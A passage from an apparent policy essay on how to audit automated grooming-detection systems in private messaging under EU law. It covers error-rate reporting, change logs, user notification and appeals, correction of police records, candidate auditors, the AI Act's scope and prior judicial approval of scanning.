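Precision is easier to track by language because reviewers judge every flag anyway. About 170 reviewed flags are enough to estimate a precision of 87% to within five percentage points. If every case Yubo identified in the EU in 2024 began with an automatic flag, its software raised about 5,200 flags. That would be enough to estimate precision separately for the larger languages, but perhaps not for Latvian or Maltese. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language.

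Companies should also publish estimates of recall by language, since software that can barely process a language raises few false alarms in it. Comparing social groups would require chats donated by volunteers.

#### A log of changes

A detector may change considerably within months of passing a test. A platform can alter how Roblox's Sentinel works, for instance, just by changing Sentinel's examples. The consultants who advised Ofcom suggested that a significant update might require a product to qualify again, but they did not say what counts as significant. If every new example counted, a platform that continually updates its collection would never finish qualifying.

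The company could log each change to the threshold, the examples or the model, with the date and the reason, and rerun the same confidential test after each one. The evaluation tool that ROOST describes for Sentinel 2.0 could do this with little extra work. Only a large change in the results would require a full new test. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, so that an auditor could check that the company is running the version that passed.

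### After a flag

Under the EU exception, users whom a company reports but does not block may never find out. Some secrecy is justified, because immediate notice would give a groomer time to delete evidence. A fair rule would delay the notice for a fixed period, which a court could extend if police asked. German law similarly requires police to notify people affected by secret surveillance once this no longer endangers the investigation.

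It is less clear whether companies should notify people whose chats a moderator read and dismissed. In the earlier example, there would be thousands of such people for every million chats, and a message about suspected grooming could frighten a teenager or cause trouble at home. A neutral line in the account's privacy settings showing how many times a moderator had read the user's chats would be gentler.

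Someone who did not take part in the original decision should hear any appeal, see the same passage the reviewer saw and let the user explain the context. If the company rejects the appeal, an outside body should be able to overrule it. The Digital Services Act gives users of public platforms access to independent dispute bodies, but private messaging services generally fall outside that rule.

Winning an appeal against a company does not correct the police's records. Each organisation that received the report, which may include NCMEC, Europol and a national force, can hold its own copy. EU law obliges police to correct inaccurate personal data and to inform those they have shared it with, but it does not bind NCMEC, which is in the United States. A company that learns it made a mistake should therefore have to withdraw the report and ask every recipient to correct or delete it. Police should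 also report outcomes back to companies, because in the San Francisco case police cleared the father but Google kept his account closed. The EU exception only leaves companies free to ask police to confirm that a report has arrived, which doesn't tell them whether it was right.

Deletion protects users but makes auditing harder. Companies must delete data as soon as they no longer need it, including chats that turn out to be harmless, and must delete the rest within 12 months. An auditor who arrives after six months cannot check whether moderators wrongly dismissed a grooming case, because the chat has already been deleted, so auditors need to sample decisions as moderators make them.

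### What companies reported under EU law

The EU's first exception already required companies to publish a yearly report on their scanning. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its assessment of scanning in 2023 and 2024, shows how little the companies disclosed:

| What the rules required | What the five companies provided |
|---|---|
| A standard form for the 2024 report | None of them used it |
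| Errors for each technology | Combined figures for all technologies, or no error rate |
| Type and volume of data scanned | Volumes from LinkedIn and Microsoft only |
| An impact assessment and prior consultation | No information on whether either had taken place |
| Number and outcome of complaints | Figures from all five, but without the reasons for reversing decisions |

The companies argued that the reporting form came too late. They had a point, because the Commission adopted it on 25 November 2024 and reports covering that year were due by the end of January 2025. A company can't easily break down its errors by technology if it hasn't counted them separately. But companies already had to report errors for each technology before the form was adopted.

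The missing scan volumes matter most for grooming. Yubo did not disclose how much it scanned, so outsiders know roughly how many of its flags were wrong but not how likely an innocent chat is to be flagged.

The error rates are not comparable either, because each company chose how to calculate its own. Suppose a service scans 2 million harmless chats and flags 1,000 chats in all. Moderators reject 200 flags and act on the other 800. Users appeal 40 of those decisions, and the company reverses four.

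| Method | Calculation | "Error rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Yubo | Flags rejected ÷ all flags | 20% |
| LinkedIn | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals | 10% |
| Meta | Decisions reversed ÷ decisions taken | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | Flags rejected ÷ harmless chats scanned | 0.01% |

All four figures describe the same software, so Meta's 0.12% and Yubo's 13% for 2024 do not show that Meta's detection is a hundred times better. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% because it had reversed no decisions and counted no appeals, and Microsoft thought it had too little data to calculate a rate. A standard form would help only if it specified the formula and required companies to report the raw counts.

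Meister, a journalist, asked the Commission for the companies' reports in December 2025 (*Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"*, 2025). The Commission extended its deadline, missed the new one and then released ten documents, two from each company. Yubo had also published its report on its website. A single public archive would make such requests unnecessary.

The new exception repeats most of the old duties. The first reports are due around the end of January 2027, and the Commission must again draw up a standard form. But the Commission has 18 months to report on how the law is working. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council approved the law on 23 July 2026, so that assessment will probably not be due until early 2028, about two months before the law expires on 3 April. Last time, the Commission proposed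 an extension more than three months before the expiry date. Lawmakers could again have to decide before seeing the evidence, while police warn of lost investigations, as Europol did in the spring of 2026, according to Agence Europe. Requiring the assessment a year before the law expires would be a simple improvement.

### Who could do the checking?

Data protection authorities are the obvious choice to oversee these systems in the EU. The exception puts them in charge of supervision, and the GDPR lets them demand access to personal data, order a company to stop processing it and impose fines. Google and Meta filed their reports through Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland's authority would normally take the lead on them, as France's would on Yubo. This concentrates much of the work in a few offices. The law requires governments to give the authorities enough staff and money, but the staff need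 to include specialists who can test language models as well as lawyers. The authorities' record is also weak, since none seems to have stopped the companies that kept scanning when the first exception lapsed.

Ofcom has technical staff, and before it can order a company to scan, it must obtain an expert's report, send the company a warning notice and consider matters such as privacy law and freedom of expression. Campaigners wanted it to assess the effect on human rights when it approves a technology. Ofcom answered that it can only do this properly once it knows which service would use the technology. That is reasonable, as long as the later assessment is thorough. But Ofcom's accuracy standards apply only to technology that it might order a service to use, so a company that scans voluntarily doesn't have to meet them.

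The proposed EU Centre on child sexual abuse could check companies' reports before they reach the police. It would be well placed to measure how many are wrong, and the Commission presents independent verification as a remedy for the current gaps. However, the Commission wanted to put the Centre in The Hague, close to Europol, which has asked for unfiltered access to scanning data. The Centre's purpose would also depend on scanning, so another body should audit the accuracy of the detectors.

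Outside auditors could bring technical skill, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by appointing the auditor and billing the company. Courts can protect individuals and strike down unlawful schemes, but they rely on someone bringing a case, and most people whose messages are read by a moderator will never find out.

Any of these bodies that tests a detector on real private chats exposes those chats to another stranger. A regulator can reduce the exposure by running the test inside the company's own systems and taking away only the counts. Invented chats avoid the exposure. Roblox has published a synthetic set for testing its personal-information classifier, and a similar set for grooming would help in comparing products. But invented conversations may not resemble what children write, and offenders could use a public set of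 grooming chats as a script, so a regulator would have to keep the set confidential.

A regulator could also test a detector on volunteers' phones, much as Chehbouni and colleagues trained theirs on simulated phones. Each phone would run the detector on its owner's chats and send back only the number of chats and flags. The owners would read their own flagged chats and mark them as harmless or not. About 5,200 adults with 50 chats each would provide the 260,000 chats the test needs. The test would measure false alarms but not recall, because volunteers are not typical users and few groomers would take part honestly. The other people in the chats would not have agreed to the test, though nobody new would read their messages. Nobody seems to have tried such a test for grooming.

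### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and declared levels of accuracy. These requirements would fill several of the gaps in the scanning rules, but a company's grooming detector probably does not count as high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several police uses, such as software that profiles people during a criminal investigation. These entries cover systems that the police use, that others use on their behalf, or that EU bodies use to support them. They do not seem to cover a company that scans voluntarily, since it acts on its own behalf even if it reports what it finds. That might change under a detection order, because the state would be requiring the company to search. The EU Centre might be covered if it used AI to sort reports for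 the police. School monitoring software also seems to fall outside the list, where the nearest entry concerns misconduct during tests.

The Act also bans software that uses only a profile of a person to predict whether they will commit a crime. A detector that examines what an adult wrote to a child relies on the adult's conduct, so the ban is unlikely to apply. A risk score based only on account data is closer to what the Act bans, especially if a company sent it to the police.

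### Should a judge approve scanning first?

The European Parliament wants a judge to approve scanning a specific suspect's messages. The strongest reason to require approval first is that every other check happens after software, and often a moderator, has already examined an innocent person's messages. But scanning only suspects would not find groomers whom nobody suspects yet.

Having judges approve every flag would be impractical. In the example, the detector flags about 10,000 of a million chats, and at ten minutes each, a judge would need almost 1,700 hours to review them. If judges saw only the 170 chats that one moderator had confirmed, they would need about 28 hours. The judges' check would protect innocent people from a police investigation, but the moderator would already have read their chats.

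A judge could also approve a whole scanning programme for a limited period, after reviewing the company's error rates and hearing from the data protection authority. The company would have to justify the programme in advance. This would be stricter than the present system, in which the company decides and the authority advises, but it would not satisfy Parliament, because the programme would still scan people who are not under suspicion.

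The main objection to requiring a judge's prior approval is delay, which is a serious problem when a blackmailer can ruin a child's life within hours. However, a service can warn the child, hide a message or restrict an account within seconds, without involving the police or a judge. Reports to the police are already so slow that one more day for a judge to review an ordinary case would make little difference.

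Urgent cases need an exception to advance review. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a court or independent body must normally approve police access to communications data beforehand, but that in a justified emergency the review can take place shortly afterwards. The same rule could work for grooming reports. If a child seemed to be in immediate danger, the company would report the chat at once and a judge would review the report within a few days. If the judge found no good reason for the report, the police and any other recipients would have to delete the chat.
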